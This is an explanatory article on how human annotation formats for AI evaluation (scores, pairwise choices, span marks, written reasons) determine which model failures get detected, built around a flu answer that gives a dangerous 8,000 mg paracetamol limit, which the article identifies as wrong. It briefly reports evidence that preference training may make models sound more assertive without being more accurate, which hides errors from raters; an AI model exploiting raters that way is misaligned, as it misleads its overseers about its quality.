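# How the format of human annotation determines which model failures an evaluation can detect

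## How a rating task turns a flawed output into data

In a human evaluation of an AI model, a developer runs the model on a set of prompts and shows the outputs to raters, who may be crowd workers, subject experts or ordinary users. Each rater reads an output and records a judgment of it on a form. Developers use the completed forms to compare models, to decide whether a model is ready for release, and to train reward models, which learn from human judgments to score outputs automatically. People who use the results normally work from the forms without rereading the outputs, so for most practical purposes the evaluation misses any fault that isn't recorded on a form.

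An annotation format is what a form asks the rater to provide, and four formats cover most current practice. An overall score is one number for the quality of a whole output. A pairwise preference is the rater's choice of the better of two outputs for the same prompt. In span marking, the rater highlights the exact faulty passage. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines each mark as a start point, end point, category and optional reason. A written reason is an explanation in the rater's own words. It is one kind of rationale, a term that also covers excerpts the rater copies or highlights as evidence for a label.

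Formats that take less effort also record less information. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that comparisons between outputs are easy to collect but leave out how much better the winner was, and why. Many designers combine formats for this reason. In *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors, raters highlight a span, name the error type, grade how critical it is and write an explanation. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), raters of healthcare chatbots answered "Yes", "Somewhat" or "No" on four qualities, including accuracy and completeness. They also recorded a voice note for each rating and compared the models in pairs.

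### One wrong dose on four forms

Suppose an adult with flu asks a model how to bring down a fever at home. The answer is about 300 words long and nearly all of it is good, including the advice on rest, fluids and when to see a doctor, and the explanation of how paracetamol works. But a few words in one sentence give the maximum daily amount of paracetamol as 8,000 mg. The usual adult limit is 4,000 mg, or eight 500 mg tablets, and an overdose can cause fatal liver damage.

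A careful rater, who checks the figure, and a hurried one, who skims, each evaluate this answer. For the pairwise form, they also need a second answer to the same question. The flawed answer is A, and answer B has the right limit but stiffer prose.

| Format | Careful rater's form | Hurried rater's form |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Pairwise preference | B | A |
| Span marking | "8,000 mg" highlighted; type: dosage; severity: major | no marks |
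| Written reason | "Daily maximum is double the safe limit. The rest is fine." | "Clear, friendly and complete." |

The careful rater's 2 shows that something is wrong with the answer, but not what. A rambling answer with no dangerous advice could earn the same score. Even a careful rater could defensibly give the dangerous answer a 4 if the guidelines are to rate overall quality and nineteen out of twenty sentences are good.

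The preference for B also doesn't show the rater's reason, because a rater who merely disliked A's tone would tick the same box. And if B had contained the same 8,000 mg, the careful rater would have had to choose based on style, and would quite likely have picked A, as the hurried rater did.

Span marking records where an error is and what kind it is, which is enough for someone else to check it. Its weak point is that a blank form can mean either that a careful rater found a flawless answer or that a hurried rater missed the errors, and the only way to tell is to reread the answer.

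The written reason works best here because the careful rater's comment would let a developer fix the problem without opening the output. But that depends on the rater choosing to mention the dose. The hurried rater's comment is arguably worse than a blank, since "complete" implies that somebody checked.

### Where the dose error can go missing

Between the flawed answer and a decision about the model, the error can drop out at four steps:

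1. The rater does not notice it.
2. The form has no place for it.
3. Averaging buries it.
4. Nobody reads the record.

This list is a way to compare formats, not an established theory, and one could reasonably divide the process differently. For example, a rater who sees the 8,000 mg and thinks it harmless doesn't fit the list neatly. Here that case counts under the first step, because the rater has not recognized the figure as a fault.

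Even experts can miss many errors at the first step. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) gave two doctors clinical notes from a test set in which about half the notes contained one wrong sentence and the rest contained none. The doctors judged correctly whether a note contained an error in 80% and 72% of cases. In a journal experiment described in *Keep calm and carry on*, peer reviewers spotted on average about three or fewer of the nine major errors that the experimenters had planted in each paper. Peer reviewers write free text and can object to anything, so the form did not prevent them from reporting the other errors.

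At the second step, the rater knows about the fault but cannot record it. A choice between A and B gives the rater no way to report that both answers are dangerous. A form with many fields can fail in the same way if none of them covers the fault. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a medical answer whose score on a rubric, a fixed list of criteria, does not drop even though a dose is wrong by a factor of a hundred. The graders were AI models, but a human rater limited to the same rubric would also have no way to record the dosing error.

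Averaging then shrinks the error's effect on the score. If one rater in five catches the error and scores the answer 2 while the others give it 5, the mean is 4.4. Even if all five caught it and gave the answer 1, a single such answer among 500 would lower the model's mean score by only 0.008 compared with a perfect 5. Voting can remove the error altogether, since a majority vote over five raters discards anything that only one or two of them flagged. *JuICE* uses a stricter rule and keeps an error span only if all the human validators agree that it is an error. It does this to avoid recording errors that are not there, and it also has two AI models search the same outputs for errors the raters may have missed.

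Finally, an annotator can write down precisely what is wrong with an answer, but that information is lost if the team reports the mean score and nobody reads the comments. Spoken reasons take even more work to use, since someone has to listen to them or transcribe them before anybody can search for the word "dose".

Errors can be lost at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters notice 70% of dose errors, the form can record every one they notice, a majority vote keeps half of those, and someone reads 80% of what is left. The share of dose errors that reaches a decision is then 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28. A better form directly improves the second factor, which is already 1 in this example. It might also raise the first, if having to mark passages makes raters read more closely, so the steps are not independent.

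### Five kinds of failure

How easily a fault slips through depends on its shape as well as on the form. Variations on the flu answer illustrate five kinds.

The wrong dose is a localized failure, a fault confined to a small part of an otherwise acceptable output. Annotators can easily miss it or let the good parts of the output outweigh it, but highlighting it is simple once they notice it.

A fault can also be spread over the whole output. If the same answer gave the right dose but was written throughout in medical jargon, every sentence would be accurate, but a layperson with a fever could not follow it. A low overall score captures this fault quite well, whereas a rater who highlights faults must either mark all 300 words or pick a few arbitrary examples.

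Next, suppose the answer omits the warning that many cold and flu remedies already contain paracetamol, so a reader who takes one alongside paracetamol may overdose. The rater has no words to highlight, and can find the omission only by comparing the answer with an idea of what a complete answer would contain. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) attribute more than 80% of the severe errors in AI medical recommendations to omissions rather than wrong recommendations.

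A shared failure is a fault that appears in both of the outputs being compared, such as the 8,000 mg when A and B both contain it. The category exists only because of the pairwise format. If raters see the same two answers one at a time, the fault is an ordinary localized one.

The remaining kind is a failure that the task's designers did not foresee. For example, an answer may keep steering the reader toward one brand of tablet, while the form covers accuracy, clarity and tone. This gets recorded only if the form has an open space and a rater thinks to use it. Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics did worst on errors that are hard to list in advance, including wrong doses. A designer might think of "dosage" as a category, but the particular number that a model will get wrong is harder to guess.

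These kinds overlap. The 8,000 mg error is always localized, but it is also shared if the other answer repeats it, and unforeseen if nobody wrote a criterion for it.

### Recall, false alarms and agreement

Recall and false alarms describe how well a rating task catches failures. Recall is the share of real failures that raters record. If 40 answers contain a wrong dose and the raters record 20 of them, recall is 0.5. A false alarm is a recorded failure that isn't real, such as a flag on a correct dose that looked high to the rater. Either measure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. For example, a rater who flags every answer has perfect recall but raises a false alarm on every correct answer.

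Measuring either one requires an answer key. Researchers can make one by planting errors, as Ben Abacha and colleagues did, but on ordinary outputs nobody knows in advance where the faults are. So evaluators usually report how far the raters agree, which they can compute without a key. Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that if different people following the same guidelines give different labels, the labels cannot all be correct, so agreement is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

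The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. For example, if two raters each check 100 medical answers and flag those with a dangerous error, percent agreement is the share of answers that both flag or both leave unflagged.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater 1 passes | 10 | 70 | 80 |
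| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 answers, so percent agreement is 0.80. Much of that would happen by luck, though. Each rater flags 20% of the answers. If both scattered their flags at random, they would both flag an answer 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both pass it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, which makes a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters actually achieved:

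kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. According to Artstein, computational linguists generally accept values above 0.8 as reliable, so the 80% raw agreement is rather poor.

Cohen's kappa works for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends it to more by comparing raters in pairs. If two of three raters flag an answer, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so that answer contributes one third to the observed agreement. To estimate chance agreement, Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own flagging rate, while Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels. In the table above, both raters flag at the same rate, so both methods give 0.375. When the rates differ, the results differ too, usually only slightly. In an example from Artstein and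 Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), two raters put 30 and 40 of 100 items in the same category and agree on 70 items overall, which gives 0.348 for Cohen's kappa and 0.341 for Fleiss'.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It tolerates missing ratings and lets the analyst choose how much weight each disagreement gets. On a five-point overall score, for example, squaring the difference makes a 4 against a 5 count as 1 and a 1 against a 5 count as 16. For yes-or-no flags, alpha nearly matches Fleiss' kappa, apart from a correction for small samples, and is about 0.378 in the worked example. Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that alpha differs from Cohen's kappa even with two raters and no missing labels, because alpha pools the raters' labels, as Fleiss' kappa does. On their 100 items, alpha is about 0.344,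 compared with 0.348 for Cohen's kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) incorrectly states that the two are equivalent in this case.

None of this applies directly to span marking, because kappa needs a fixed list of items that every rater labels, and raters who mark spans decide for themselves how many there are and where each one starts. Kasner and colleagues therefore measure, among other things, how much the highlighted characters overlap.

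Correcting for chance matters most when failures are rare, as serious harms usually are. Artstein gives the example of a text of some 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to the phenomenon of interest. If two raters each marked 200 words and symbols with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text, but their kappa would be just below zero.

### How raters can agree and all be wrong

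Even a well-chosen coefficient measures whether raters agree with each other, not whether they are right. In the table of 100 answers, kappa is 0.375 regardless of what a pharmacist would find by checking every dose. If the only real errors were the ten answers that both raters flagged, each rater would have a recall of 1 and ten false alarms. If there were 40 real errors, consisting of those ten, the 20 that only one rater flagged, and ten that both passed, each rater would have a recall of 0.5 and no false alarms.

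The right way to combine the two raters' flags also differs between those versions. If the evaluators count only joint flags, they make no mistakes in the first version but miss 30 of the 40 errors in the second. Counting a flag from either rater raises recall in the second version to 0.75 but adds 20 false alarms in the first. Without the pharmacist, the evaluators cannot know which version is true. The disagreements may be the most valuable entries in the data, even though they look like noise.

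Raters can agree perfectly and still miss every instance of an error. If ten of the 100 answers are gibberish, another ten contain the 8,000 mg error, and both raters flag exactly the ten gibberish answers, kappa is 1 but recall for dose errors is 0. In a milder case that Artstein recounts, raters scored the coherence of a computer character's replies. Alpha was 0.786 overall but only 0.097 on the half of the replies in which the character dodged the question. The raters could tell evasions from direct answers but could not reliably tell one evasion from another.

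Raters can make the same mistake for ordinary reasons. Artstein and Poesio observe that two witnesses may share a prejudice, and two raters may also share a gap in their knowledge. If neither knows the limit for paracetamol, both will pass the answer. James adds three other causes: guidelines that oversimplify the task, groups of experts with the same background and blind spots, and time pressure, which pushes people toward superficial judgments and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. If five hurried raters all give the flu answer a 4, they agree completely, even though the answer recommends an overdose.

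## Overall scores: what one number keeps and loses

A rater who gives the flu answer a single score from 1 to 5 has to combine several judgments. The advice is mostly accurate, the tone is friendly, and the length is about right, but one figure could put someone in hospital. Guidelines for overall scores rarely explain how to weigh these against each other, so each rater applies their own weights, usually without recording them.

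People can agree about an output's qualities and still disagree about how good it is overall. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two answers. All seven found answer A warmer and answer B more direct, and six found A more persuasive, but three picked A overall and four picked B. This is only one case, and it involves a choice rather than a score, but an overall score also hides how much weight the rater gave each quality.

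We can model a rater as someone who starts from a base score and subtracts a penalty for each fault they notice. This is crude, since a rater might refuse to give more than 2 to anything dangerous, however good the rest is. But it lets us easily calculate how averaging changes a fault's effect on the score.

### How averaging dilutes a fault

Let m be the mean score of answers without the fault, f the share of answers that have it, and p the penalty, meaning the average number of points it costs an answer. The model's mean score is then

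(1 − f) × m + f × (m − p) = m − f × p

A failure lowers the mean score by its frequency times the number of points raters deduct for it. If it occurs in 2% of answers and raters deduct half a point each time, the mean falls by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Evaluators would need a very large sample to detect that drop. If a new version of the model acquired this failure but was also slightly friendlier throughout, the friendliness could easily add more than 0.01, so the mean score could rise.

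The mean also doesn't distinguish a common minor fault from a rare severe one. A fault that turns a 5 into a 1 in 0.25% of answers also lowers the mean by 0.01 (0.0025 × 4).

The formula follows from arithmetic if the fault doesn't change how people score the other answers, and it fits a recent experiment well. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For one group, two of the 18 were refusals with a short explanation, and these averaged 1.91 on a five-point satisfaction scale. A group that saw no refusals gave its answers an average of 3.38. The formula predicts a drop of 2/18 × (3.38 − 1.91) ≈ 0.16, which matches the observed drop. With about 120 people in each group, the drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), even though one answer in nine was a refusal and refusals scored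 nearly a point and a half lower.

At the end, the participants also rated the system as a whole on 13 items, such as competence and usefulness, which the researchers averaged into one score. This score did not differ significantly between people who had seen zero, two or four refusals.

The penalty p also shrinks when raters miss a fault, because mostly those who notice it take points off. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral verdict. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. Sound explanations got an average trust rating of 3.23 out of 7. Flawed ones got 1.99 from people who flagged an error and 3.12 from people who missed it, so an unnoticed error barely lowered trust. Noticing the error doesn't explain the whole gap between 1.99 and 3.12, since people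 who already distrusted the explanation had more reason to look for errors.

Scores also depend on what raters can check an output against. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people gave different quality scores to different types of error, and they judged two types, including wrong colours, more severely when they could see the accompanying image. Most raters of the flu answer have no comparable reference for the dose unless they look it up.

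### Which faults moved the score in 2023

One way to recover the hidden weights is to have other people mark the faults separately and see which ones go with low scores. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. The texts came from human writers and four models that performed well at the time (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Cohere's Command).

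One group of crowd workers scored the outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes or no to questions about ten types of error:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's scope, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
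- inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said
- self-contradiction

The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression to predict the score from the ten error marks. Each error type's weight is the expected drop in the score when that error is present. Unlike ordinary regression, Lasso penalizes the total size of the weights, which reduces weak ones to exactly zero. Six of the ten types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones.

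Hosking and colleagues note that the four types with no weight were the rarest, so the missing weight doesn't show that raters don't mind them. The paper says these types occurred in under 1% of outputs, but its table of error rates puts only harm and scope below 1%, and grammar at about 1.1%. Hosking and colleagues expect harm and bad grammar to affect scores where these errors are more common.

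The regression loses rare faults for much the same reason that the mean does. Hosking and colleagues set the strength of the charge to 0.01. In the usual software version of Lasso, an error type that occurs independently of the others then gets a weight of

p − 0.01 / (f × (1 − f))

or zero if this is negative. For a fault in 2% of outputs that costs half a point, that is 0.5 − 0.51, so the weight is zero. When f is small, the condition for vanishing is roughly f × p < 0.01, which means that a fault disappears from the regression if it moves the mean by less than 0.01.

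The same calculation strengthens the finding about refusals. They occurred in about 1.9% of outputs, and factual errors in 6.0%. Lasso would therefore have shrunk the weight for refusal by about 0.54 points, compared with only 0.18 for factual errors, but refusal still had the largest weight.

The low weight for factual errors is harder to interpret. Raters who marked errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, whereas raters who scored quality only had to imagine how happy they would be with the response. The scorers may have cared little about factual errors or failed to notice them.

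There is some evidence that looking for errors changes the overall scores people give. The error markers also scored each output overall, and their scores tracked almost every error type more closely than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Of the top two models, people without the list scored Falcon slightly above MPT (3.79 to 3.76), while the error markers, who found inconsistencies in 8% of Falcon's outputs and 3% of MPT's, scored MPT higher (3.77 to 3.66). These gaps are small and could be chance, though crowd workers' overall scores have also misranked translation systems. Having people look for errors before they score is therefore a plausible improvement, but Hosking and colleagues paid 60p per pair of outputs for error marking, compared with 30p for scoring.

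### Refusals and other faults that are hard to miss

Nobody seems to have rerun this regression on newer models. Nahar and colleagues' experiment is the closest recent test. Most of their participants saw a mixture of true answers, false answers and refusals. Every group that saw this mixture was most satisfied with the true answers, then the false ones, then the refusals. On average, false answers scored about 0.75 points lower than true ones, and refusals scored roughly 2.3 points lower than true ones. Hosking and colleagues found the same order in 2023.

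Failure to notice errors can't fully explain this, because the same people rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones. To some extent they knew the false answers were worse, but they still preferred them to no answer. However, the experiment covers only two of the ten error types, and the researchers prompted the models to produce false answers, which may differ from the mistakes models make on their own.

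Evidence on how much people care about correctness is mixed. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) found that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors of which of two model-written explanations people preferred. Perhaps correctness matters more when the whole task is to judge an explanation. But this study also used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1, so it doesn't show that raters have changed since 2023.

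The evidence on refusals is more consistent. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites Pasch's analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models. In that analysis, refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to answers that partly complied. The effect of refusals on what users do next varies more. Kireyev used chat logs to measure whether users sent another message after a refusal. Refusals clearly discouraged users from doing so in 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, and had no distinguishable effect in the other 6.

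Overall scores are therefore useful for finding a model that refuses too much, but not for deciding whether a particular refusal was right. If a model doesn't know the maximum dose of paracetamol, "I can't answer that" is much safer than "8,000 mg", but judging by the satisfaction ratings, "8,000 mg" would score higher.

Overall scores are also good at detecting faults that appear throughout a model's outputs. If a model writes every answer in medical jargon, f is close to 1, and nearly every lay reader notices. A half-point penalty then lowers the mean by about half a point instead of 0.01. Tone is just as pervasive, which is one reason it can influence a score much more than a single wrong figure.

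### The halo effect

In the simple model of penalties, raters judge each quality separately, but real raters often don't. The halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality, or of the whole, influences their judgments of other qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, defines it for measurement as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability explains. Some correlation is legitimate, because students who write good sentences may also tend to write good arguments.

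Hosking and colleagues found signs of a halo effect with an attention check. In some pairs, one of the two outputs came from the same model but answered a different prompt. For example, a rater might see a request for a sloe gin recipe followed by a good summary of a news article. The summary deserves a low mark for relevance, but the mismatch doesn't make it less accurate, and raters were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

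Raters gave the output that didn't match its prompt the lower overall score more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly did not mark it down for repetition, refusal or formatting, but they did mark it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though neither depends on the prompt.

Some raters may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", but that can't easily explain the extra self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of the whole response and then judge the details in light of it. They didn't test this directly, but if it's right, this halo effect should also help answers that look good. The flu answer's clear explanation of how paracetamol works would make the figure next to it look more trustworthy.

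The early opinion can even come from something other than the output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use a model for three tasks. Beforehand, a web page described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Before using it, people who saw the flattering description rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, and those who saw the unflattering one rated it 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, although the description had no effect on the quality of the work. How much people changed their minds depended on whether the model had met their expectations, but not measurably on how well they had done the tasks.

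Raters scored the model after a whole session, so the effect on scores for single outputs may be smaller. Evaluators can remove this influence by hiding the model's name, as Nahar and colleagues did, but they can't hide an answer's tone in the same way.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested tone in a second experiment with 1,500 outputs. They gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and included some outputs with no style instruction as a baseline. Separate groups of crowd workers scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each output was. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

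This table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every crowd mark was correct, crowd workers found only about a fifth of the errors in the baseline outputs and less than a tenth in the assertive ones, though they may have found more than half in the cautious ones. The pattern was the same for inconsistency, which crowd workers marked in 2.6% of assertive outputs and the researchers marked in 19.3%.

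The researchers' figures are shaky. The 300 outputs cover five writing styles, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only about two errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. But none of this explains why the crowd's rate halved in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found at least as many errors as in the baseline.

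Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues are cautious about the direction of causation, since good answers may simply sound more assured. They also found that Llama 2 13B, trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same quality score. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality, because the two models also differ in other ways.

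The crowd workers in the table answered a specific yes-or-no question about factual errors rather than giving an overall score, so the overall score can't explain all of this. The finer form gave them a place to record each error, but confident wording still made them less likely to do so.

Park and colleagues also asked people directly about errors and found a similar effect with explanations from newer models. When the explanation was hedged, 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures appear to include sound explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but their chart also shows a drop for flawed explanations, most clearly for omissions. Tone made almost no difference to how much people trusted the explanation or agreed with its verdict, so the effect on error marking seems better established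 than the effect on overall ratings.

Hosking and colleagues suggest trained and motivated raters, precise instructions and several examples as partial remedies, but they did not test them. For the flu answer, the most direct fix is probably to show the rater the correct dose. The rater can then check the figure in a few seconds, even if nothing in the sentence sounds doubtful.

### Separate scores for each quality

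Many evaluations ask for a separate score on each of several criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and tone. This preserves some of the information that a single overall score loses. Suppose an overall score is the average of five criteria, and the wrong dose lowers accuracy from 5 to 1 but leaves the other four at 5. The overall score falls only to 4.2, while the accuracy score shows the full drop.

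Averaging over answers still dilutes the error. If 2% of answers have a wrong dose, the mean overall score falls by 0.016 and the mean accuracy score by 0.08. The second drop is five times as large but still small, because a separate score increases the penalty for each error but doesn't change how often errors occur. Reporting the share of answers that score 1 or 2 on accuracy helps more, since a fault in 2% of answers then shows up as 2%, if the raters notice it.

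Judging models on separate criteria reveals differences between them. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people talked to pairs of models, drawn from 28, and picked the better one on each of four criteria and overall. xAI's Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Participants chose between models rather than scoring them, and the two methods can give contradictory results, but separating criteria should help with scores too. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on attributes such as arithmetic accuracy in one dataset, although rankings by attribute generally agreed with the overall ones.

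A criterion only helps if the outputs give raters something to judge. On "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65% of comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when raters chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely bring out these qualities. A developer might take the ties as evidence that the models are equally safe, when most of the conversations may never have tested safety.

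Adding more criteria also runs into the halo effect. In a pilot study, Petrova and colleagues had 514 people rate models on 30 separate scales. When they tried to group the scales into five factors, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, above the possible maximum, so they could not separate the two using these ratings. They settled on four criteria. A halo would produce such a high correlation, but so would models that are good or bad at everything, and an evaluator can't distinguish these explanations from the ratings alone. A mismatched-input test makes this possible because the evaluator knows in advance which scores should stay the same.

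Finally, someone has to choose the criteria. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 15 practitioners wrote criteria for AI judges and revised them after seeing how the judges applied them to real outputs. Designers of forms for human raters could do the same by testing a draft on a sample of outputs before finalizing the list. That would catch a missing criterion for brand promotion, for example, if the sample included an answer that promoted a brand.

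## Pairwise preferences: what a comparison reveals and cancels

A rater who picks the better of two answers doesn't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the usual argument for this format, that someone may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, yet confidently choose the more accurate or safer of two. But a choice shows only which answer the rater preferred, so evaluators need a way to turn many choices into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

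### From choices to scores

The model gives each answer a score s. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. To fit the model, evaluators choose the scores that make the observed choices most probable. They can rank whole AI models the same way, by giving each one a single score and treating each vote as a match between two models. Public leaderboards usually convert these scores to a scale borrowed from chess. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) explains that a lead of 400 points on this scale means ten-to-one odds of winning, and that the average of 1,000 is only a reference point.

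The average has to be arbitrary because, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out, the formula depends only on the difference between scores. If we add any amount c to both, nothing changes:

(s_A + c) − (s_B + c) = s_A − s_B

A fault that lowers both answers' scores by the same amount is a negative c, so it doesn't affect the choices, however serious it is.

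### One wrong dose, then two

Suppose that without errors the friendly flu answer A would score 1.5 and the stiffer answer B would score 1.0. Suppose also that a careful rater deducts 3 points for the 8,000 mg error.

| Answers with the wrong dose | Score of A | Score of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.5 | 1.0 | 62% |
| A only | −1.5 | 1.0 | 8% |
| Both | −1.5 | −2.0 | 62% |

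Careful raters reject an answer by a wide margin when it contains a safety error and the other answer doesn't, but when both contain the same error, they choose exactly as they would between two safe answers.

Hurried raters weaken the signal even when only one answer is wrong. Suppose answer A gives the wrong dose, and wins 8% of comparisons when raters notice the error and 62% when they don't. If one rater in five notices, A wins 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 62% ≈ 51% of the time. The error lowers A's win rate by about 11 points, but an evaluator who sees only the 51% can't know that A would otherwise have won 62%.

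An error that both answers share cancels out completely only if the rater penalizes both equally. If A prints a dangerous dose in bold and B buries the same dose in a long paragraph, a rater might notice it only in A and choose B. That vote would count as evidence for B, although B is just as dangerous.

Failures can also cancel between models when they occur in different answers. Suppose two otherwise equal models each get the dose wrong in 10% of answers, independently of each other. Only the first model is wrong in 9% of comparisons, and only the second is wrong in another 9%, so each wins half the votes. If both error rates fell to 1%, each model would still win half, so a leaderboard containing only these two models would not show a tenfold fall or rise in their error rates.

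### Ties and "both are bad"

When raters can declare a tie, a tie doesn't show whether the answers were equally good or equally bad, and it may not even show that the models are equally capable. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Rating systems predicted results 1–3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored draws when updating ratings. Draws were about a third more likely on questions that GPT-4.1 labelled as very easy or highly objective, but the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. For example, on an easy, objective question such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, a tie is likely if both answers are right, and probably also if both repeat the same mistake.

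Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two such extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that a generalized version of Rao and Kupper's model matched arena votes better than counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. But this doesn't bring back the shared failure. In Davidson's version, the chance of a tie is

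P(tie) = ν × e^((s_A + s_B)/2) / (e^s_A + e^s_B + ν × e^((s_A + s_B)/2))

where ν controls how common ties are. Adding c to both scores multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by e^c, so it cancels again. The same is true of Rao and Kupper's model.

An option to reject both answers works better. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, treat rejection as a third choice and fix its score at zero, so that a positive score means "acceptable". The chance of rejection is then

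P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^s_A + e^s_B)

The 1 in the denominator stays the same when both scores fall, so a shared failure now changes the result. With the scores from the table, careful raters reject both safe answers 12% of the time and both dangerous answers 74% of the time. Among raters who pick a winner, A still gets 62% in each case. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* for Chatbot Arena's "both are bad" votes by imagining a bad model with its score fixed at zero.

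Evaluators can still discard this information after collecting it. Rho and Lee note that HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset for training reward models, excludes items that raters marked "Neither response is valid". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) counts both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model when calculating ratings. That is reasonable if the aim is only to rank the models, but two dangerous answers then affect the ratings in the same way as two excellent ones.

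The rejection option also depends on what people consider acceptable, which can change over time. A plain choice avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change in that period. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. It rose even among votes from the same network address, so new voters can't explain all of the increase. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend.

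The data can't show whether voters raised their standards or got better at spotting faults. Either way, the raw share is a misleading measure of progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share across the whole site barely changed between those months, from 19.4% to 20.6%.

They suggest correcting for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation to measure it. In their data, this cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also suggest asking for a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability. Ideally, raters would judge each answer's acceptability on its own, because a "both are bad" button can't record that only A is dangerous. A rater could then record "A preferred, neither acceptable", which is what an evaluator of the flu answers needs to know.

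### Why comparing can sharpen judgment

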